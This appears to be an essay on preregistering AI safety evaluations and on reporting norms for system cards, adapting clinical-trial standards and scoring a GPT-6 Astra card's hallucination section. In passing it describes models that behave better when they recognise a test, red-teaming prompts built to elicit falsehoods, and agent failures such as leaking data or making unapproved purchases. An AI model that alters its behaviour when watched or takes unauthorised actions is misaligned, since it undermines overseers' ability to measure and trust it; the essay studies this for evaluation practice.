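A dated plan makes the developer's choice of measure only partly visible. Readers can see where the developer departed from the plan, but not what it tried before writing the plan. The plan also has to be specific, because a developer that registers only that it will "measure hallucinations" can still pick from the five measures that one set of answers can produce. Someone also has to do the slow work of checking the results against the plan, as *COMPare* did for trials.

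The claim that visibility changes behaviour is the weakest part of the argument. In medicine, journals could refuse to publish an unregistered trial, and sponsors seeking FDA approval widely complied with its rules. AI developers publish their own system cards, so nobody else can refuse publication. Unless a customer, regulator or outside evaluator insists on a preregistered plan, a developer loses little by not having one. A draft from the US standards agency NIST favours preregistration, but adoption is negligible so far. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found the preregistration field empty for all 635 benchmarks it covered.

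Planning may not improve a researcher's own habits much either. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman describes a study in which six doctoral students registered a machine learning task in two stages, before training and before opening the test data. Afterwards, three of the six, who had just explained why preregistration matters, said they would have responded to a disappointing score with steps such as retuning the model and trying it on the test data again. That would have biased the result unless they reported it.

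The claim that registration helps readers is easier to defend. Readers who know that a figure is the registered primary outcome can reasonably give it more weight than a figure the developer could have picked from twenty, even if registration doesn't change how developers behave.

### What PREP-Eval asks evaluators to register

PREP-Eval is the most detailed protocol for registering AI tests. Its ten authors include Anka Reuel of Stanford and two staff of the European Commission's AI Office, who write in a personal capacity. An evaluator works through six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, writing a project plan, collecting data, analysing it, and drawing conclusions. After writing the plan, the evaluator files it in a time-stamped repository. After drawing conclusions, the evaluator adds a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

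Carro and colleagues showed what the plan contains by reconstructing one for a 2023 project in which Stephen Casper and others searched for prompts that would make GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, state falsehoods.

| What the evaluator registers | Entry for the GPT-3 project |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out how vulnerable the model is to prompts that elicit false statements |
| Target | GPT-3, version text-davinci-002 |
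| Success criteria | Raise the share of false output from about 30% to above 70%, using reasonably diverse prompts |
| Resources and constraints | Human labels for 20,000 statements; no existing classifier of falsehoods |
| Risks | Poor labels; prompts that work but are too similar |
| Method | Train a classifier on the labels, then use it to train a prompt generator |
| Analysis | Generate 100 prompts and measure the diversity and falsehood of the results |
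| Timetable | Six one-month stages |

The generated prompts produced falsehoods 74% of the time, compared with 30% for ordinary prompts. This met the 70% target, but the margin of error with 100 prompts is about nine percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 70%. The prompts were also supposed to be diverse. Most were about American politics, but the project had no agreed measure of diversity, so nobody can say whether it met that criterion. Preregistration can improve a test even when nobody is tempted to cheat. If the team had registered this plan, a reviewer could have asked for a measure of diversity before the work began.

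Carro and colleagues allow the evaluator to keep the plan private or share it only with a trusted reviewer. They say the protocol isn't suited to very short timelines or purely exploratory work, and probably can't cover everything a large lab does for a leading model. They leave open who would receive and manage the registrations.

They also exempt routine evaluations whose methods and criteria are already standard. This exemption is risky for system cards, because a hallucination rate that appears in every card is routine, and an unannounced change in how it is measured would mislead many readers. A developer could instead register the test once and reuse the plan at each launch, which would take very little extra work.

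### Registering a study for the next model

A developer can test a current model within minutes, so it may know the result before it registers anything. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol to address this in studies that use language models as measuring tools. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, registers it along with rules for which future models are eligible, and then runs the study on the first eligible model released. The researcher can't have tuned the prompts to that model because it wasn't available when the procedure was registered.

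The team tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or not, and presumably none were AI-written. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a manipulation as successful if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

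Manipulations that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. The team also followed its own advice and registered the experiment in March 2026. The next eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

In the diary result, about a quarter of all usable runs crossed the 53% line, compared with 27% of the runs that followed a successful manipulation. Picking a winning prompt on the old model therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage on the new one, as the protocol is meant to ensure. But most of the wins were probably luck. A model guessing at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 wins reached 59%, the level needed for conventional statistical significance.

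In the review task, by contrast, 26% of the manipulations carried over to other models, although only about 12% of all usable runs crossed the threshold. Some prompts evidently misled several models, so the protocol only partly protects against them.

An outside tester could adapt the idea to hallucination tests by registering a plan now and running it on the next model that any major developer releases. The median wait in the study was about ten days. The same plan would be less credible coming from a developer, because it can try the test on its own unreleased models. A tester could also register the grading instructions and use the next eligible model as the grader, but would then need bridging runs to compare the scores with older ones.

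### Sealed plans and published hashes

A developer may not want competitors to read its test plans months before a launch. It can instead publish a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. SHA-256, a standard method, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly write a second file that produces the same one. The developer publishes the string, runs the test and then releases the plan. Anyone can compute the hash of the released file and check that the two strings match. (If a rival could guess the whole plan, the developer should add a long random number to the file first. Otherwise the rival could hash every plausible plan until one matched.)

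The date of a preregistration needs independent confirmation. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a machine learning study, filed hashes with the Open Science Framework, a public research registry, at four points in October 2026. The registry recorded the times and kept the entries hidden until the paper appeared. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes for its 16 planning documents, but the dates come from the researchers' own computers. The paper describes them as a record, not as proof.

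Redacting a document after hashing it also stops it from matching its hash. *ContextEcho* (2026) hashed 15 documents and then removed author names from six of them for anonymous review, so those six no longer matched. A developer that wanted to withhold dangerous test questions would have the same problem, so it should hash the questions and the analysis plan separately.

A hash also doesn't show how many plans exist, so a developer could seal ten plans, each with a different metric, and open only the one that made its model look best. Thomas and colleagues point out that one existing registry blocks near-duplicate submissions and that another makes every registration public after an embargo. A registry for AI tests would need similar rules, or at least a public count of each developer's sealed plans.

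Software for this already exists. A funding appeal on Manifund, a site for charitable projects, describes a tool that puts nine details of a test into a file, hashes it and obtains an independent time stamp. Its developer says that this proves only that the pass mark was set first, and that the tool can't yet link a plan to the run that followed it. As of late August 2026, the tool had no paying customers.

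### A registered hallucination test

Suppose a developer expects to release a model in April. On March 2, it registers the following plan, either openly or as a hash. All the details are invented.

| Field | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Overall error rate: wrong answers divided by all questions |
| Secondary outcomes | Accuracy; error rate among attempts |
| Questions | 2,000 drawn at random from a private pool, after the developer has frozen the model |
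| Settings | Release version, default effort, no search |
| Comparison | The current model, with the same questions and settings |
| Grader | A named version of another company's model; two people recheck 200 grades |
| Number of runs | One; if the software fails, repeat the whole run and report both |
| Rule for claiming an improvement | The 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero |
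| Earlier testing | Three unfinished versions, each tested on 500 other questions |
| Publication | All outcomes, whatever they are |

On March 20, the other company withdraws the grader. The developer registers an amendment that names a replacement and gives the reason. It hasn't yet run the test, so it can't have chosen the new grader for its effect on the result.

The developer runs the test in April. The new model gets 160 questions wrong (8.0%) and the current one gets 240 wrong (12.0%). The difference is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.9, so the developer can claim an improvement.

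Three days later, the developer's staff find that 50 questions have faulty answer keys. The new model had lost marks on 30 of them and the current one on 20. Without those questions, the rates are 6.7% (130/1,950) for the new model and 11.3% (220/1,950) for the current one. The developer registers a second amendment, and this time it has to say that it had already seen the results. It should also explain how its staff found the faults. If they rechecked only the questions that the new model got wrong, they would have found mostly faults that hurt the new model.

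The launch post then gives 8.0% as the registered result and 6.7% as the corrected one, and links to the amendment. Readers may well decide that 6.7% is the better estimate. When OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate and then changed it back, readers had no comparable record.

### Objections to registering model tests

Models keep changing until launch, so a plan written in March may not fit the model released in April. Staged registration largely solves this problem. The developer first registers the test and the rules for later decisions, then adds details such as the model version once they are settled. One such rule, from Vaccaro, is that the tester will switch to harder questions from a backup set if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. The plan can also require rerunning the test if the model later changes.

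Repeated runs again let a developer choose the best one, so the plan needs to limit the number of runs. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system that generates personalised content, capped the number of changes allowed, recorded every failed attempt, and ruled out reusing test data as fresh evidence once it had been revealed. A developer could do the same, though it would need a good supply of unused questions.

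A published plan could also leak the test or help developers train for it. Sealing the plan keeps it from competitors and out of training data collected from the internet, but doesn't stop a developer from training on its own questions. To prevent that, an outside organisation would have to write the questions and withhold them until the developer had frozen the model.

Red-teaming, in which testers search for ways to make a model misbehave, is harder to plan because the testers don't know what they will find. In the GPT-3 project, the team realized partway through that it needed a third label for statements that were neither clearly true nor clearly false. Testers can still register how many hours they will spend, what access they will have and how they will rate the severity of what they find. They can then report their discoveries as exploratory and register a second stage that measures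 how often the same attacks work on new cases. The second stage gives a credible success rate for known attacks, but no plan can show how many attacks the testers missed.

A lab can also run the test first and register it afterwards. This is the most serious objection, and neither sealing nor staging prevents it. A drug company would struggle to do this because a trial takes months or years and leaves dated records at hospitals and ethics committees, but a model can finish a benchmark in minutes. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on Norwegian law, published a locked plan at 16:18 one afternoon in October 2026 and logged the first attempt to run it less than 13 minutes later. It also declared a deviation from the plan, because it published the list of models after the runs instead of before any result. Nothing suggests misconduct, but a reader can't tell from the time stamps alone whether anyone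 had run the test before the plan was published.

Some economists argue that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because researchers can search through so many versions. Both have a point, since low cost increases the temptation to search and also makes cheating easy. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Researchers who had something to hide would then have to lie on the record, which is riskier than staying silent. But this is still an honour system, as Hullman says of her own protocol. A better safeguard is for an outside party to control the questions, because a developer without them can't run the test in secret.

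Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Registration doesn't solve this, because a developer could follow its plan exactly and publish an accurate figure that still poorly predicts what users will see. Sealing the plan helps only by keeping it out of the model's training data. A developer can at least register how it will look for signs of recognition, for example by counting the runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test, and commit to reporting those runs separately. This count would miss runs in which the model recognises the test without mentioning it.

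## Reporting checklists and whether developers follow them

A dated plan helps readers only if the final report is detailed enough to compare with it. In medicine, the standard for reporting randomised trials is CONSORT, a checklist and flow diagram. AI researchers have recently written several checklists of their own, and two teams have measured how well published AI results meet them.

### How CONSORT developed

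CONSORT stands for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. Two separate initiatives proposed rules for trial reports in 1994, and their work led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996. Revised versions followed in 2001, 2010 and 2025. A companion checklist, SPIRIT, has covered trial protocols since 2013.

Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) updated the 2010 checklist in *CONSORT 2025 Statement*. They searched the literature for criticism of the old version, surveyed 317 people (mostly statisticians and other methodologists) and discussed the results with 30 invited experts. They added seven items, revised three and deleted one, which left 30. *CONSORT 2025 Statement* opens with the statistician Douglas Altman's line that "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done", but readers of system cards often have to do so.

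### The items that bear on conflicting figures

The *CONSORT 2025 checklist* requires authors to define each outcome in four parts: what they measured (systolic pressure, in the blood pressure trial), how they turned it into a result for each patient (the change since the start), how they combined patients' results (the average), and when they took the measurement (twelve weeks). To define a hallucination rate as fully, a developer would have to state what its grader counted as an error, which responses were in the denominator, how it combined repeated runs, and which model version and settings it used. OpenAI's launch post included almost none of this for Astra's 4.2% figure.

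Authors must also report and explain important changes made after the trial began. The 2025 revision extended this item to any outcome or analysis that the investigators hadn't specified in advance. If they report an analysis of patients over 65, for example, they must say whether they planned it or thought of it after seeing the data.

The flow diagram shows how many patients the investigators assigned to each group, how many received the treatment and how many they analysed, with reasons for the losses. In the blood pressure trial, the pill beat the placebo by 7 percentage points (52% against 45%) when the company counted everyone assigned to the pill, and by 15 points when it counted only those who kept taking it. Both differences have a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so the first could easily be chance, while the second suggests the pill works. Readers need to know which patients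 the company counted to tell whether the trial succeeded.

CONSORT requires a margin of error, or something equivalent, for every primary and secondary outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, it also requires both absolute and relative effects. In the pill example, the absolute effect is 7 more patients helped in every 100, and the relative effect is 16% more patients helped. An advertiser would naturally choose the relative figure. OpenAI gives only the relative effect when it says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. The underlying rates for Sol and Astra could be 30% and 10%, or 0.3% and 0.1%.

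An item added in 2025 covers how investigators looked for harms. If investigators ask every patient about dizziness at each visit, they will record more of it than if they wait for patients to complain. Counts of AI models' errors also depend on how the errors are found. Users flag only the mistakes they notice, so a count of flagged conversations will miss the most convincing falsehoods, which a fact-checker might catch.

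The remaining relevant items cover who influenced the trial and whether others can check it. Authors must describe the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting, which is much more useful than the funder's name. They must also declare their conflicts of interest and explain where and how other researchers can get the patient-level data and statistical code. But CONSORT is only a reporting standard, so it can't make anyone share the data.

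### Whether CONSORT improves trial reports

The main evidence is a 2012 Cochrane review by Hopewell and colleagues of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than trials in journals that didn't, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The 27 comparisons also used overlapping sets of trials, so they aren't independent tests.

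The review can't show that endorsement caused the improvement. Journals with more staff and stricter editors are probably more likely to endorse CONSORT and would publish better reports even without it. But a journal can also endorse CONSORT without enforcing it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* told the *COMPare* team that it had never required authors to comply. If many endorsing journals did the same, the review would underestimate what an enforced checklist could achieve.

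Hopewell and colleagues also say it is unclear whether authors now give more informative reports or just tick more boxes. A complete report can still describe a bad trial, such as one that tests an antipsychotic against the wrong dose of a rival drug. A specialist might notice the problem from the stated dose, but most doctors wouldn't.

### STREAM and the two kinds of evaluation card

The AI checklist closest to CONSORT is STREAM, which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* for developers who publish such results and outsiders who review them, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria and a scoring guide. For each criterion, a developer gets partial credit for supplying the minimum information and full credit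 for also supplying most of the rest.

Several criteria cover details that have caused confusion about Astra. The developer should state the number of test items, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, how many times it ran the test, and how uncertain the result is. If a model did the grading, the developer should name it and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other graders. The developer should also say what result would have changed its conclusion, whether it registered this in advance, and how long its staff had to interpret the results before release.

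Some of these details could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer withhold them from the public if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This is a sensible compromise, although readers then depend on how carefully that body reviewed the details.

STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it doesn't apply to hallucination tests or red-teaming. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other risks, such as hacking. Most of its criteria on graders, versions and uncertainty would need hardly any rewording for a factual quiz.

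EvalCards, by contrast, are meant for any general-purpose model. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (*EvalCards*, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short summary for developers to publish with each model. It lists the languages and types of input tested, each benchmark with its metric and prompting method, the safety results, and any outside risk assessments. The developer should also name a team to handle challenges to its claims and publish deadlines for replying. CONSORT has no equivalent, though one would have helped the *COMPare* team when it wrote to medical journals.

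Dhar and colleagues filled in sample cards for existing models from the developers' documentation. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, lists 11 capability benchmarks, six of them without a metric, and its safety section is empty. The card for OLMo 2, a small American model, gives a safety score of 80.6 but no metric, so a reader can't tell what the score measures. These are minor models, but their cards show how quickly a fixed format exposes gaps that are easy to overlook in a long document.

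The similarly named *Evaluation Cards* is a different project, whose many authors include Reuel and Hardy, the researchers who criticised OpenAI's changes to its launch figures. The team worried that evaluators wouldn't fill in another form, so their software compiles the cards automatically from leaderboards, test logs and benchmark descriptions. Each card lists the information that is missing. A policymaker might see "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", while a researcher would see the names of the missing settings. The project gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

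### Guidance from governments

NIST, the American standards agency, published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31 and described the practices as voluntary. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

In July, a group of ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, published a guide that builds on the NIST draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, so it places no duties on developers. Some of its advice would still be valuable in a system card:

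- Adjust prompts and settings on one set of questions, and report results from a separate set, typically 20% to 30% of the total.
- Check an automated grader against human judgement on a representative sample.
- Number each version of a test, so that readers can distinguish a major redesign from a bug fix.
- Record every setting tried, including those discarded, and the reason for the final choice.

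The advice on version numbers would have helped when OpenAI re-ran Astra on "slightly updated" alignment tests. If OpenAI had called the tests version 1.1 or version 2.0, readers would have had some idea of how much had changed.

But the guide excludes red-teaming, most of the special problems of testing AI agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way. It therefore omits most of what a developer reports about deception, prompt injection and unauthorised actions. It covers factual quizzes such as AA-Omniscience better, though it doesn't prescribe how to count abstentions. It also excludes the interpretation of results, where many of the disputes begin.

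Outside evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which addresses pressure from the companies whose models they test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, follows it and says that developers have no authority to redact its results to hide unfavourable findings. When SecureBio redacts material, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. A developer's own tests lack this protection because the same company runs them and decides what to publish.

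### Three model reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to assess the reports for three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections.

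| Model report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Laboratory protocols, open-ended questions | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. Questions about human graders, for example, are irrelevant to a test that a computer marks.

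Of the 23 criteria that the comparison counted, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one of the reports. (STREAM lists 28, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, which probably explains the lower number.) Each company could therefore have improved its report a great deal by copying the others. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores to compare with the model's, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

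None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None contained example questions, a full account of how the testers tried to get the best performance from the model, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test on biological weapons but showed none of the questions. With so few questions, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

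The virology test shows how a missing explanation can mislead readers. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology problems, which matters when judging whether a model has become more dangerous. OpenAI stated which version it used but not how that choice might affect the scores. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it.

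All three reports came out before STREAM did, so their low scores don't show that the companies disregarded it. Reed and colleagues deliberately chose detailed reports from companies that had promised to test for these risks, so the industry average was probably worse. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might score some criteria differently.

The more serious limitation now is age, because several generations of models have appeared since and no one seems to have published a similar comparison for the system cards of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* rates the major developers and praises Anthropic's transparency, but partly for publishing its system prompts and its specifications for how models should behave. That is little evidence of how well the company documents a particular test. In September, Campsie,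 Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect 'em all?* that companies often report different tests, or report the same one with different versions, tools or settings.

Individual cards from 2026 also vary in what they report. Anthropic's June card gives the number of prompts in its tests for missing tools and missing context, but OpenAI's card for Astra omits the number for its internal hallucination benchmark. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. That is plausible given how long recent cards are, but a long card can still omit the number of questions.

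### What is missing from the public record

*Evaluation Cards* covers far more results in much less depth. Its database holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The researchers checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with a minimal set of details needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, these are the maximum response length and the "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary between runs.

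At least one detail was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. For tests of AI agents, the set of details also includes the plan for the run and its limits, and nobody had supplied either. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the information in a longer list of 28 fields, which includes the benchmark's purpose and known limitations.

For the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark where both developers and outside testers had reported results, the outside testers had filled in 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers 0.0%. Because it uses the same models and benchmarks, this comparison is fairer than one across the whole database. But it only counts details that reached the database, and the software may have missed a temperature that a developer gave only in a paragraph of its system card. Some developers also don't let users set the temperature of their reasoning models,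 so a missing temperature isn't always a failure to disclose.

The researchers also checked how often different parties reported different scores. Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and 7.2% of those showed a gap of more than 5%. But in the 181 cases where different organisations had reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) had a gap that large. Disagreement can therefore look rare or common depending on which denominator is used.

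The second figure seems more relevant to a buyer who has found two scores for one model. It still overstates the problem somewhat, because the 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for random variation. On a test with 100 questions, two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much by chance.

### What the law requires

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that affect these reports, although not all the rules are in force as of December 2026. The rules mainly cover severe risks rather than everyday errors.

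The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that scientists have yet to agree on what those are. Companies can sign a more specific code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's safety before release, but the public may see only a summary. According to a footnote in the international guide, the code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it) and external validity (the result carries over to real conditions).

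These standards are demanding, and a developer that met them would have to choose a definition and a denominator. But the code leaves that choice to the developer. It also concerns "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model, so it does not obviously require a company to explain an ordinary hallucination rate.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about such risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims.

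The law is in some tension with the legislature's own reasons for passing it. In a passage quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, the legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and that the public needed standardised reports. The law makes reports compulsory but lets companies choose the tests, so two companies can both comply and still publish figures that no one can compare. Singer and colleagues treat the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later rules, which is reasonable when the science of testing is so unsettled.

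New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has adopted a framework modelled on California's.

None of these laws specifies a metric or a denominator. Their rules on revisions apply to whole documents. Signatories of the EU code must keep their reports to the AI Office up to date, and California requires a developer to justify material changes to its safety framework. Neither rule seems to cover a hallucination rate in a launch post. OpenAI could therefore change Astra's rate from 4.2% to 2% and back without breaking any of these laws, although general laws against deceptive advertising would still apply.

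### Form and substance

Critics of checklists worry that companies will learn to produce documents that look rigorous without being rigorous. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* warns that weak system cards make safety language too fluent, so that public confidence can diverge from the evidence. A developer might write a polished description of its quality control, get full marks for that item and still have a poor test. It might also become less willing to try new tests that don't fit the checklist.

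Medicine provides some support for this view. McCaslin and colleagues mention Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug in 2004. CONSORT already existed when Vioxx went on sale. A checklist can remind an honest author to report harms, but only someone with access to the underlying records can find what a company has decided to hide. Brundage and colleagues therefore want outside auditors to verify developers' claims.

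But most contradictions between AI safety figures are less sinister than Vioxx. They arise because a developer left out an effort setting, a denominator or the number of attempts, and a checklist is well suited to catching such omissions. For example, much of the gap between OpenAI's and Gray Swan's prompt injection results comes from the number of attempts.

The wording of an item also affects how easily readers can check the answer. "State the number of questions" has a short, checkable answer, but developers can respond to "Describe your quality control" with fluent prose that is harder to verify. STREAM contains both kinds of item. Its scoring guide reduces the problem by listing the details that earn credit, but Reed and colleagues still found subjective judgement unavoidable.

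Checklists also lengthen documents that are already very long. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that system cards need a clearer chain from evidence to claim more than they need extra pages. Developers can report the checklist details and make that chain clearer if they put the details beside each number. A line with the number of questions, the denominator, the model version and the margin of error would take less space than most of the charts in a system card.

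Enforcement is harder to arrange. Gringras and Salahshoor, who audited academic papers that test AI models, propose that journals reject a paper without review unless it gives the exact model version, accurately describes the model as leading or lesser and, where relevant, states whether reasoning was on. An editor could check those three items in a minute or two, but developers don't submit system cards to journals.

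## Reporting norms for system cards

No editor can reject a system card, so outsiders must be able to check easily whether it follows the rules. Under each of the eleven norms proposed here, the developer reports a number, a date, a name or a short reason, so a customer who finds a blank will know that the developer has left something out.

### Eleven norms and the trial rules behind them

| Norm | Trial rule it adapts | Fault it corrects |
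|---|---|---|
| 1. Name one primary metric for each safety claim before testing | Registering a primary outcome | Developers can pick the most flattering of several results |
| 2. Count every class of response, from questions asked to answers scored | The CONSORT flow diagram | Refusals and abstentions drop out of sight |
| 3. State the denominator beside every rate | Defining each outcome in full | One name covers several different rates |
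| 4. Give the source, size and selection of the test set | Eligibility criteria and sample size | Readers mistake error rates on hard cases for everyday ones |
| 5. Give the checkpoint, tools, effort, safeguards and fallback | Describing the treatment, including the dose | The score belongs to a set-up that customers don't use |
| 6. Name the grader and give its measured error | Describing how investigators assessed outcomes | A new grader looks like a better model |
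| 7. Give a confidence interval, the number of runs and the rule for choosing the reported one | A margin of error for every outcome | A lucky run passes for progress |
| 8. Report every planned test, and give a reason and a bridging run for each retired one | Reporting all registered outcomes | Tests vanish without explanation |
| 9. Test rivals under equal conditions, or explain the differences | Describing the comparison treatment | The rival gets the wrong "dose" |
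| 10. Say who ran the test, who paid and who could veto it | Declaring the funder's role | Readers can't see who had a stake in the result |
| 11. Keep a dated log that includes old values | The registry's history of edits | Figures change without notice |

Norm 1 applies to claims. For example, if a developer says its new model hallucinates less, it would name the one hallucination rate that could prove this claim wrong. It could still publish twenty other rates.

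Norm 5 is to report the checkpoint, meaning the saved version of the model, because one product name can cover several versions. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a table, but notes in a footnote that the Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the version in the table.

The other conditions in norm 5 can matter even more. OpenAI tests whether its models cause harm while operating a computer, for example by leaking data or making an unapproved purchase. It published four pairs of failure rates for Sol and Astra across its launch post and system card.

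| Where and how | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post, no extra protections | 22.0% | 2.4% | 9.2 |
| Launch post, with an automated reviewer | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.4 |
| System card, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| System card, with a confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |

The confirmation policy specifies when the model must stop for the user's approval. The two documents may use different tasks, but in both of them the protection helped Sol much more than Astra, which had few failures left to prevent. Users get the confirmation policy by default, so they can probably expect an improvement closer to threefold than ninefold.

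Norm 9 lets the developer compare either bare models or complete products, but the developer should say which it compared. OpenAI also ran three Claude models through the first of these tests, with the same generic harness and no extra protections. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 9.5% of the time, Claude Opus 5 failed 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 failed 18.3%. This is a fair way to compare bare models. But many customers use Claude in Anthropic's own software, with Anthropic's protections. Comparing complete products would be just as fair and might give different results.

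### The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card

The latest entry in the Astra card's change log is from September 29, 2026, and no entry mentions hallucinations. The main hallucination section has two short paragraphs and a chart, and covers one test, which uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The table below applies the norms to that section's wording and to statements elsewhere in the card that affect it.

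| Norm | Verdict | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary metric | Absent | Two metrics, neither marked as the main one |
| 2. Response counts | Absent | No counts |
| 3. Denominator | Partly reported | One metric is a rate per response, but OpenAI doesn't say how it counts a response that declines to answer |
| 4. Test set | Partly reported | The source and the reason for choosing it, but no size |
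| 5. Conditions | Partly reported | A remark that gains were largest at very low reasoning settings, but nothing on search or other tools |
| 6. Grader | Absent | No grader named |
| 7. Interval and runs | Absent | "Substantially fewer" errors, without a figure |
| 8. Planned and retired tests | Absent | No list of planned tests, and no mention of the 4.2% benchmark from the launch post |
| 9. Equal conditions | Partly reported | No rivals, and a general warning that older models' results may come from later versions |
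| 10. Who ran the test | Reported | OpenAI ran it |
| 11. Dated log | Partly reported | Dates and reasons, but no old values |

One item is reported, five are partly reported and five are absent. The missing sample size is among the worst gaps. If the error rate fell from 60% to 50%, that would be solid evidence of improvement with 2,000 conversations, but it could easily be luck with 100.

The comparison may also be unfair to Sol. OpenAI took the conversations from users of its "prior models", and if Sol was one of those models, OpenAI selected the test cases partly because of Sol's own mistakes.

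OpenAI does much better elsewhere in the same card. In its test of fixed jailbreak prompts, every refusal rate has a 95% confidence interval. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the hacking prompts, with an interval from 83.8% to 90.5%. A reader can work backwards from an interval of that width to a test of roughly 400 prompts. (All ten rates for Luna and GPT-6 Sol are, after rounding, multiples of a quarter of a percentage point, which is what a test of exactly 400 prompts would produce.)

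OpenAI also gives counts for its simulation of staff coding tasks. Across 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66, a fall of 36%. Readers can use these counts to estimate the uncertainty. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 6% to 57%, so GPT-6 Sol is probably better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. OpenAI could have given similar counts in the hallucination section with very little work.

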